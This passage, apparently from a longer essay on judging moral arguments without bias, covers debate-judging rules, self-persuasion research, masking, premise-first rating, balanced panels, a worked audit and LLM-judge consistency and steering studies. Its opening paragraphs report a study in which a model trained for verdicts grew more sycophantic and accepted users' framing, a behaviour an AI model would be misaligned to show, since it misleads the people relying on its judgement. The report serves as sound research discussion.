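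De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use whatever premises are easiest to find, which are usually the ones in the question. That would explain why it accepted the user's framing more often. If a planter asked such a model how severely to punish an enslaved man who had run away, it might give a firm, well-organised answer without addressing whether the planter had any right to own him.

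The tournament was also unlikely to improve judgement. The reward didn't depend on reaching the right verdict, so a persuasive case for the wrong duty could win. The answers competed but didn't reply to one another, so no opponent pointed out a false premise. The logic program couldn't help either, since it confirmed that two duties conflicted but couldn't represent one as weightier than the other.

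The same pattern appeared when the researchers used invented dilemmas instead of the novels, and when they also trained the model's hidden reasoning. In both cases the order of the options still mattered less than before training, but the model was more sycophantic than in the main experiment. Adding four chosen examples to the untrained model's prompt cut order-dependent verdicts to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

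The study used one small model and trained it once in each set-up. It gives good reason not to treat consistent verdicts as a sign of moral insight, but it is weaker evidence that rewarding good arguments can't improve moral judgement, because nobody has yet tried the same training with a stronger, separate judge.

### The ordinary intelligent voter

Competitive debaters answer one another's arguments, and their judges are told to set aside personal opinions. The World Universities Debating Championships puts two teams on each side of a motion. Its *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) tells judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who is well informed and open to persuasion, with no settled view on the motion. Schools competitions have similar rules. The World Schools Debating Championships' *Judge Training* tells judges to set aside their opinion of the motion and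 of specific arguments, and the National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate* gives American judges much the same advice.

The imaginary voter resembles the agnostics that some philosophers would like to consult, but WUDC adds rules about evidence. Judges should credit any argument that is not wildly implausible or contradictory unless another team rebuts it, and they should not supply the rebuttal themselves. If the abolitionist had raised the case of the farmhand's children and the other side had ignored it, the judge of 1850 would have had to give him credit, even if the judge could think of an answer.

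Other parts of the rule still let the consensus affect the result. WUDC counts "widely shared moral intuitions" as reasons for an argument, and gives little or no weight to claims that no ordinary intelligent voter would believe. A judge in 1850 could have honestly reported that ordinary intelligent voters found line 3 absurd. Under the manual, judges should not assume any geographic or cultural background for the voter, which is good protection against local prejudice, but the manual doesn't mention what century the voter lives in.

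### Bias among debate judges

Judges at elite tournaments disagree a good deal. *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges* describes a 2014 invitational tournament where 16 highly regarded judges and 40 people new to competitive debating ranked the same teams. In 20 preliminary rounds, no panel of experienced judges agreed completely before discussing the debate, and about 30% disagreed severely. Both groups tended to favour the team that closed the case against the motion over the team that opened it, and both gave the fewest points to the team that opened the case for the motion.

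 The newcomers showed this pattern more strongly, so it probably doesn't come from the habits of the debating world.

Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, also found a bias towards one side and a regional bias, but no bias by sex, in rounds at the Tournament of Champions from 2004 to 2009. But a preference for whoever opposes the motion is not a preference for a moral conclusion, because whether it helps or hurts an abolitionist depends on whether the motion defends or condemns slavery.

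The evidence on political bias is thinner. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis at Texas Tech University, found signs of it in tournament results and surveys of parliamentary debating. McKaiser, in *The Fate of Conservative Arguments in a Liberal Debate Universe*, writes that he always dreaded defending the conservative side of a moral motion. He placed among the top twenty speakers at the 2005 world championships, so his impression deserves some weight. Biased judges could explain his impression, but it could also be that most debaters are liberal and have less practice making conservative arguments well.

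### Debaters who come to believe their own side

Debaters don't usually choose their side, so economists have used debates to test how arguing affects people's opinions. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and assigned sides at random. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. They answered survey questions just before the debate and again just after it, before learning who had won.

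Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters how likely it was that certain facts convenient for one side were true, and that the side in favour would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. They also let debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The table shows how far apart the two sides were.

| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
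|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the side in favour would win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were clear before anyone had spoken, while the gap in donations was clear only after the debate. About half of the apparent rise in the confidence gap comes from a change of sample, because the researchers repeated that question after the debate only at the two online tournaments, where the gap had already been 6.9 points beforehand. The effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation for facts and confidence, and much smaller than those in most laboratory studies. But hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably reduce the gaps, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards than before. The gap in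 factual beliefs was still there the next day.

The confidence question, about other rooms, comes closest to measuring which side debaters think has the better arguments, because a debater's own skill can't affect the answer. More experienced debaters showed about half as large an effect on factual beliefs, but the same effect on confidence. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference to either effect.

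Organisers assigned sides by lot, so the debaters' earlier opinions can't explain the gap. Random assignment separates the wish to win from prior belief better than most experiments on biased evaluation do. But the wish to win may not have distorted the debaters' reasoning directly. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters had collected more arguments for their own side and seem not to have corrected for the imbalance, so part of the effect is a kind of selective search.

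The judges at the online tournaments answered the same factual questions without a side to defend. Their average answer fell between those of the two sides, and their answers were somewhat more accurate than the debaters'. They also predicted fairly well how much the debaters would persuade themselves. This supports having different people argue and judge. Schwardmann told Carnegie Mellon University that people who want to avoid persuading themselves may need a more collaborative way to look for the truth.

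Drawing lots also helps when everyone shares a view, because somebody has to argue for the side that nobody holds. At Lane Seminary, where nobody defended slavery, a draw would have made some of the students defend it. In a town that accepted slavery, a planter's son might have had to defend line 3, and might have come away slightly more inclined to believe it. But the judge would not have drawn a side, and would have kept his neighbours' view.

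## Methods that reduce the influence of the conclusion

The judge of 1850 could also have changed how he marked arguments. His neighbours' view of slavery could affect his marks through his opinion of the premises, through unequal scrutiny of the arguments, or through the rubric and reference labels that people used to check him, and no single method prevents all three.

### Replacing moral terms with neutral symbols

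Masking hides whatever tells a judge which side an argument supports. In the strictest version, somebody replaces the content words with letters:

1. The members of group A have feature F.
2. Practice P gives an owner power Q over the members of group A.
3. Any practice that gives one person power Q over someone with feature F is N.
4. Therefore, practice P is N.

Masking replaces the key terms of an argument with letters, so the judge doesn't know, for example, that P stands for slavery and N for "wrong". This keeps him from searching harder for logical flaws in arguments whose conclusions he dislikes. But he also can't assess a premise that is plausible only because it is about people who reason, plan and love, since the letters hide what it is about.

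For language models, masking works well on syllogisms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that substantially reduced the influence of believable content by restating each syllogism as its logical structure alone. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, a small model judged syllogisms poorly but was useful when it only translated them into formulas, which a logic program then checked.

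The translation can go wrong, though. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* had to allow for paraphrases and for failures to extract an argument's form. In a moral argument, a paraphrase may hide the whole dispute. For example, someone who writes F for both "human being" and "person" in an argument about abortion has already settled one of the main questions.

Some journals use a milder mask that hides only a study's results. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes a trial at *BMC Psychology* in which referees judge the rationale and methods, and see the results only after provisional acceptance. In Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016), the political scientist Mike Findley described a similar trial at *Comparative Political Studies*, whose editors sent ten manuscripts to referees and accepted three. One of the three found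 no effect and another found partly null results, which is unusual for a journal, but three papers are too few to show that the mask reduced bias. Referees and authors found it very hard to discuss what a null result would mean, and the journal didn't plan to keep the option.

The conclusion of a moral argument is harder to mask, because anyone who reads the premises can guess it. Reviewers can guess hidden information even when much more text is removed. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, which used 1,200 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, redaction made it harder for reviewers to guess who the applicants were but didn't prevent it.

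Overcoming Bias' *Conclusion-Blind Review* proposes that authors submit two versions of each paper with opposite conclusions, and reveal which is real after acceptance. This could work for an experiment, since the same procedure might have produced either result. But if an argument against slavery ended with "therefore, slavery is right", any judge would notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the premises.

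### Rating the premises before the conclusion is shown

*Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) reports an experiment in which college students rated their agreement with individual arguments before seeing a difficult legal case and again after reaching a verdict, and their ratings shifted. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) explains such shifts as reasoning in both directions, in which the premises shape the conclusion and the conclusion then skews the premises towards supporting it. Simon et al. (2004) add that most of the shift in the 1999 experiment seemed to come before the students committed to a verdict, and that the students later had difficulty recalling their earlier ratings.

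Essay markers who have read a whole argument may not be able to reliably work out how they would have judged its premises without knowing the conclusion, even if they try to ignore it. A researcher could instead show them each premise separately, mixed with premises from unrelated arguments, and record their marks before revealing the conclusion.

The judge of 1850 might have given line 3 a mark of 4 while thinking of the farmhand's children, then lowered it to 2 when he saw what conclusion it supported. The drop of 2 measures how much the conclusion influenced him. Such a drop can be justified. For example, Garrison's premise that violence is always wrong seems less plausible once one realises that it forbids the police to use violence to stop a killer. A judge should keep both marks and explain the change. Other people can then assess the explanation if it is a specific counterexample,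 and if it is only that the conclusion must be false, they know not to count it as a separate flaw.

This method prevents unequal scrutiny while the judge marks the premises, and it removes the part of his opinion of them that comes from disliking the conclusion. It wouldn't have changed the mark of a judge who already believed that property rights outweigh everything else. The judge might also have guessed that line 3 was about slavery.

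### Giving separate scores for validity and premises

Judges can see more easily where they disagree if they score validity and each premise separately. The judge of 1850 and an abolitionist would learn only that they disagreed if they compared overall marks, but with separate scores they would see that both gave full marks for logic and that most of their disagreement was about line 3.

Some evidence suggests that separate scores also lead to better decisions. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of research on reducing bias, describes a professor who studied admissions to his own department. His colleagues gave each applicant one overall mark from 1 to 6. He standardised and added up applicants' college grades, test scores and the rigour of their college, and the total predicted first-year performance better than his colleagues' marks did. According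 to the review, this works only with criteria that reliably predict the outcome. Moral arguments have no equivalent of first-year performance, so nobody can check in this way how much the premises should count relative to the logic.

Explicit criteria make LLM judges more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 650 questions with six answers each and had them compare every pair of answers in both orders. They counted how often a verdict depended on the order, and how many verdicts they would have to change to get a consistent ranking. (A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking.) Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

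Feng and colleagues think that models apply different standards to different pairs. When they had the models write their own rubric before judging, inconsistency between the two orders of a pair fell by 16.1% and inconsistency in the rankings fell by 11.0%. These are useful gains for one extra step, but they don't show that the models became fairer, because a model can consistently apply a rubric that favors certain conclusions. For example, a rubric that deducted marks for disrespecting property would lower the score of every abolitionist argument.

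Scoring an argument's premises and logic separately can stop a judge who dislikes a premise from marking down the logic. The judge's opinion can still affect the score for the premise, and whoever writes the rubric can still build a consensus view into it.

### Considering the opposite

Asking people to be fair seems to do little. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the capital punishment experiment with new instructions, as Stafford (2017) describes in *How to overcome bias*. They told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

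Participants who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment. By Stafford's account, those who considered the opposite showed no bias in their ratings, and their opinions didn't become more extreme. In their abstract, Lord and colleagues claim only that considering the opposite had a "greater corrective effect". They found this again in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The result is impressive for one sentence of instructions, especially since neither payment nor a short logic lesson has clearly reduced bias in judging arguments.

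The judge of 1850 could have tried this on the proslavery argument about guaranteed food and shelter. If the same argument had recommended slavery for white farmhands, he would have looked for a counterexample immediately, and any he found would also have worked against the original.

The method may help less with the judge's opinion of line 3. In one experiment described in the debiasing review, people judged whether traits such as riskiness predict success as a firefighter. They read the evidence more accurately if they first explained two possible relationships instead of one. A follow-up suggested that this helps only when the alternative seems believable, and under a consensus, the opposite moral view may not seem believable to anyone. A judge doesn't have to find another conclusion plausible to ask Lord and colleagues' question, which is whether he would have accepted the same reasoning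 for that conclusion. So the method mainly prevents unequal scrutiny, and it might do so even when everyone agrees.

Longer lessons in fair-mindedness can backfire. In *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, Wolfe and Britt (2008) gave 84 students a text meant to correct the idea that a good argument is just a collection of facts. Afterwards, students who were good at argument were less likely to leave the other side out of their essays, but weaker students were more likely to do so. They studied writing rather than marking, but anyone who trains markers should still test them afterwards.

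### Panels balanced by opinion

On a contested issue, a researcher can recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents and average their marks. Suppose an argument deserves a mark of *m*, each supporter adds *b* out of sympathy, each opponent subtracts *b*, and everyone shares an error *e*:

supporters' mark = *m* + *e* + *b*

opponents' mark = *m* + *e* − *b*

average = *m* + *e*

Averaging supporters' and opponents' scores cancels the effect of their sympathies if the two groups are equally biased in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove errors they share. If an argument deserves a 6, and supporters overrate it by 1.5 while opponents underrate it by 1.5, the groups give it 7.5 and 4.5, and the average is correct. If both groups also underrate it by 2, they give it 5.5 and 2.5, and the average is 4. If supporters instead add 2 and opponents subtract only 1, with no shared error, the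 average is half a point too high.

A balanced panel can therefore reduce the effects of unequal scrutiny and of opinions about the premises, as long as people disagree. It can also supply fairer reference labels for checking an LLM judge. But most existing datasets can't be rebalanced, because they don't record what the annotators believed. Feng and colleagues found that panels of LLM judges improved performance by up to 15%, but that figure measures consistency, and a panel of models can be consistent without being balanced.

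Someone also has to decide which disagreements a panel should represent equally. Equal numbers from each side are a sensible default for abortion but a poor one for a plain question of fact. If half of a panel in 1850 had denied that enslaved people could reason, line 1 would have got a lower mark than it deserved.

### A worked audit

To measure how far a judge still favours one side, a researcher can use four arguments, a good one and a flawed one for each of two opposite conclusions. The two good arguments can't both be sound in the logician's sense, because opposite conclusions can't both be true. For example, the four could be invented arguments about assisted dying for terminally ill adults.

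| | It should be legal | It should be illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Adults may refuse treatment that would save them, because they have authority over their own deaths. The same authority covers a dying adult who asks for a lethal drug. | Some dying people would ask for the drug only because they felt like a burden. Doctors can't reliably identify them, and nobody can undo a mistake. |
| Flawed | Adults may refuse treatment that would save them. | Some dying people feel like a burden. |

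Each flawed argument keeps the opening idea and leaves out the reasons that connect it to the conclusion. Suppose a judge gives the following marks out of 10. (The marks are invented too.)

| | Legal | Illegal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Flawed | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 7.5 | 3.5 | |

The two effects are differences between averages:

effect of quality = 7 − 4 = 3

effect of the conclusion = 7.5 − 3.5 = 4

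The effects of quality and conclusion are both large. The judge gives good arguments 3 points more than flawed ones on each side, but he also gives arguments for legalisation 4 points more than arguments of the same quality against it. His marks are therefore useful only for ranking arguments that share a conclusion. Here the flawed argument for legalisation beats the good argument against it by 6 to 5. A flawed argument for the favoured conclusion always beats a good argument against it when the effect of the conclusion is larger than the effect of quality, because the difference between the two effects equals the difference between those two marks.

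The judge would have passed if the researcher had tested only whether he noticed quality, but testing only for bias might have led her to reject him even though he is good at spotting gaps. She could instead correct his marks by subtracting 2 points from each argument for legalisation and adding 2 to each argument against it. Both good arguments would then get 7 and both flawed ones 4.

Four marks are far too few for this. If a judge's marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each effect also has a standard error of 1.5. With 25 topics, the standard error falls to 0.3. The UFAL-CUNI team warn of the same problem in tests of language models, where small samples may not distinguish a real content effect from noise. A smaller gap between good and flawed arguments on one side also needs careful interpretation. The judge may be worse at spotting flaws there, or may have had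 little room to mark the good argument higher after giving the flawed one 9. Trippas and colleagues discuss a similar artefact in studies of syllogisms.

The correction also assumes that the paired arguments match in quality. If the argument about undetectable mistakes is weaker than the one about authority over one's own death, the judge was partly right to rate it lower. Also auditing judges who oppose legalisation helps, because if they too prefer the argument for it, that argument may really be better. When all the judges share a view, the researcher can still compute the effect of the conclusion, but can't use this comparison to help tell whether it reflects bias or a real difference in quality.

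A fair judge should give one side higher marks than the other on some topics. According to *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, a policy may have lopsided drawbacks or benefits, and seeking a perfectly even compromise between the two most popular positions is a mistake. If essays against slavery have better evidence than essays for it, they should get higher marks on average, and a rule that forced the averages to match would reward the side with worse evidence.

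### Swapping the stance in tests of language models

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how evenly models write about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. The researchers gave each model the same instruction about both subjects. One LLM judge compared the tone and framing of the two responses, and another scored how helpful each was. For example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

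They then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to be even-handed and helpful, using about 500 prompts for each aim. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Model | Even tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

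Phan and colleagues needed both scores because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model that hedges about everything is even-handed but useless, and one that argues for whatever the user wants is helpful but slanted. An LLM judge trained only to mark both sides equally would have the same problem, since it could give every essay 5 out of 10. In the audit, the effects of conclusion and quality would then both be zero.

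The training clearly worked on the small model, and Phan and colleagues used different judges for training and for the final scores, so the model is less likely to have learned only one judge's preferences. But they tested what models write, not how models grade arguments. They also had to assume that the paired subjects deserve similar treatment, and they relied on LLM judges to decide what counted as slanted. If those judges shared the same views, those views would affect the labels.

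### Changing a model's internal activations

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes from layer to layer. Researchers can change these numbers while the model is working, a technique called activation steering. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used it on syllogisms. They averaged the activations from arguments that a model had judged correctly, subtracted the average from those it had got wrong, and added a multiple of the difference when the model judged new arguments:

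new activations = old activations + *α* × difference

With *α* fixed, this method reduced the content effect in most of the models but not in two of them. Valentino and colleagues noticed that negative values of *α* generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive values on invalid ones. So they wrote a program that predicts from the activations whether an argument is valid and sets the sign of *α* accordingly.

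| Model and method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed *α* | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed *α* | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed *α* | No gain from 77.8% | No gain from 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sign chosen for each argument | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |

The accuracy gains are real, but the drop in the content effect is harder to interpret. As in the SemEval competition, the measure can fall merely because a model becomes less likely overall to label arguments valid. A fixed *α* seems to act at least partly by changing that likelihood.

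Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combined steering with masking. They recorded a model's activations on syllogisms written with letters, such as "All X need Y". They then trained small networks to predict such activations from the ordinary version, and blended the prediction into the model as it worked. Their score is a better measure of belief bias:

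score = accuracy × (1 − belief gap)

The belief gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. The score reduces a model's accuracy according to the size of this gap, so a model with 80% accuracy and a belief gap of 30 points would score 56. Across six models, the average English score rose from 58.1 to 97.0. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it only to 72.0, while fine-tuning, which changes the model permanently, raised it to 95.9.

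All six steered models were more accurate on ordinary syllogisms than the unsteered models were on the versions with letters, so removing the content can't fully explain their accuracy. Maraia and colleagues trained the small networks with labels for which arguments were valid, so the networks probably learned to recognise validity too. This isn't a problem for syllogisms, whose validity can be determined by logic. But people would have to label moral premises, and the networks would learn those people's views.

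Steering also has side effects. In Valentino and colleagues' tests, it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a different test of deduction from 62.2% to 52.2%. In Maraia and colleagues' tests, it harmed performance on factual subjects more than on formal reasoning. Both methods need access to a model's internals, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders. A judge that suppresses content would also struggle to mark line 3, because marking it requires knowing what it means to sell somebody's children.

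### Rewarding clever arguments for absurd views

Methods that hide or discount the conclusion may also help cranks. A reader of Overcoming Bias expected conclusion-blind review to help parapsychology, since referees could no longer reject a careful-looking study because it found telepathy. Similarly, a well-written argument with no gaps that a public nursery should raise everyone's children may get a high mark from a judge who rates the premises first and doesn't score the conclusion.

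An argument's mark may describe the argument correctly but still be a poor guide to what to believe. Suppose a judge receives 1,000 arguments for surprising moral conclusions, of which 10 are good and 990 are flawed. If he passes every good argument and catches 90% of the flawed ones, he also passes 99 flawed arguments, so about 91% of the arguments he passes are flawed. If he publishes only the highest-scoring arguments, he will mostly publish those whose flaws are hardest to find.

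He can reduce this risk by reporting how plausible he finds the conclusion next to the mark, without combining the two. Readers of the nursery argument would then see a high mark for its reasoning and a very low probability for its conclusion, and would know he probably missed a flaw. The judge of 1850 would have reported the same combination for the antislavery argument if he had marked line 3 before seeing where it led. His low probability would have been wrong, but the high mark would have given others a reason to reexamine the argument.
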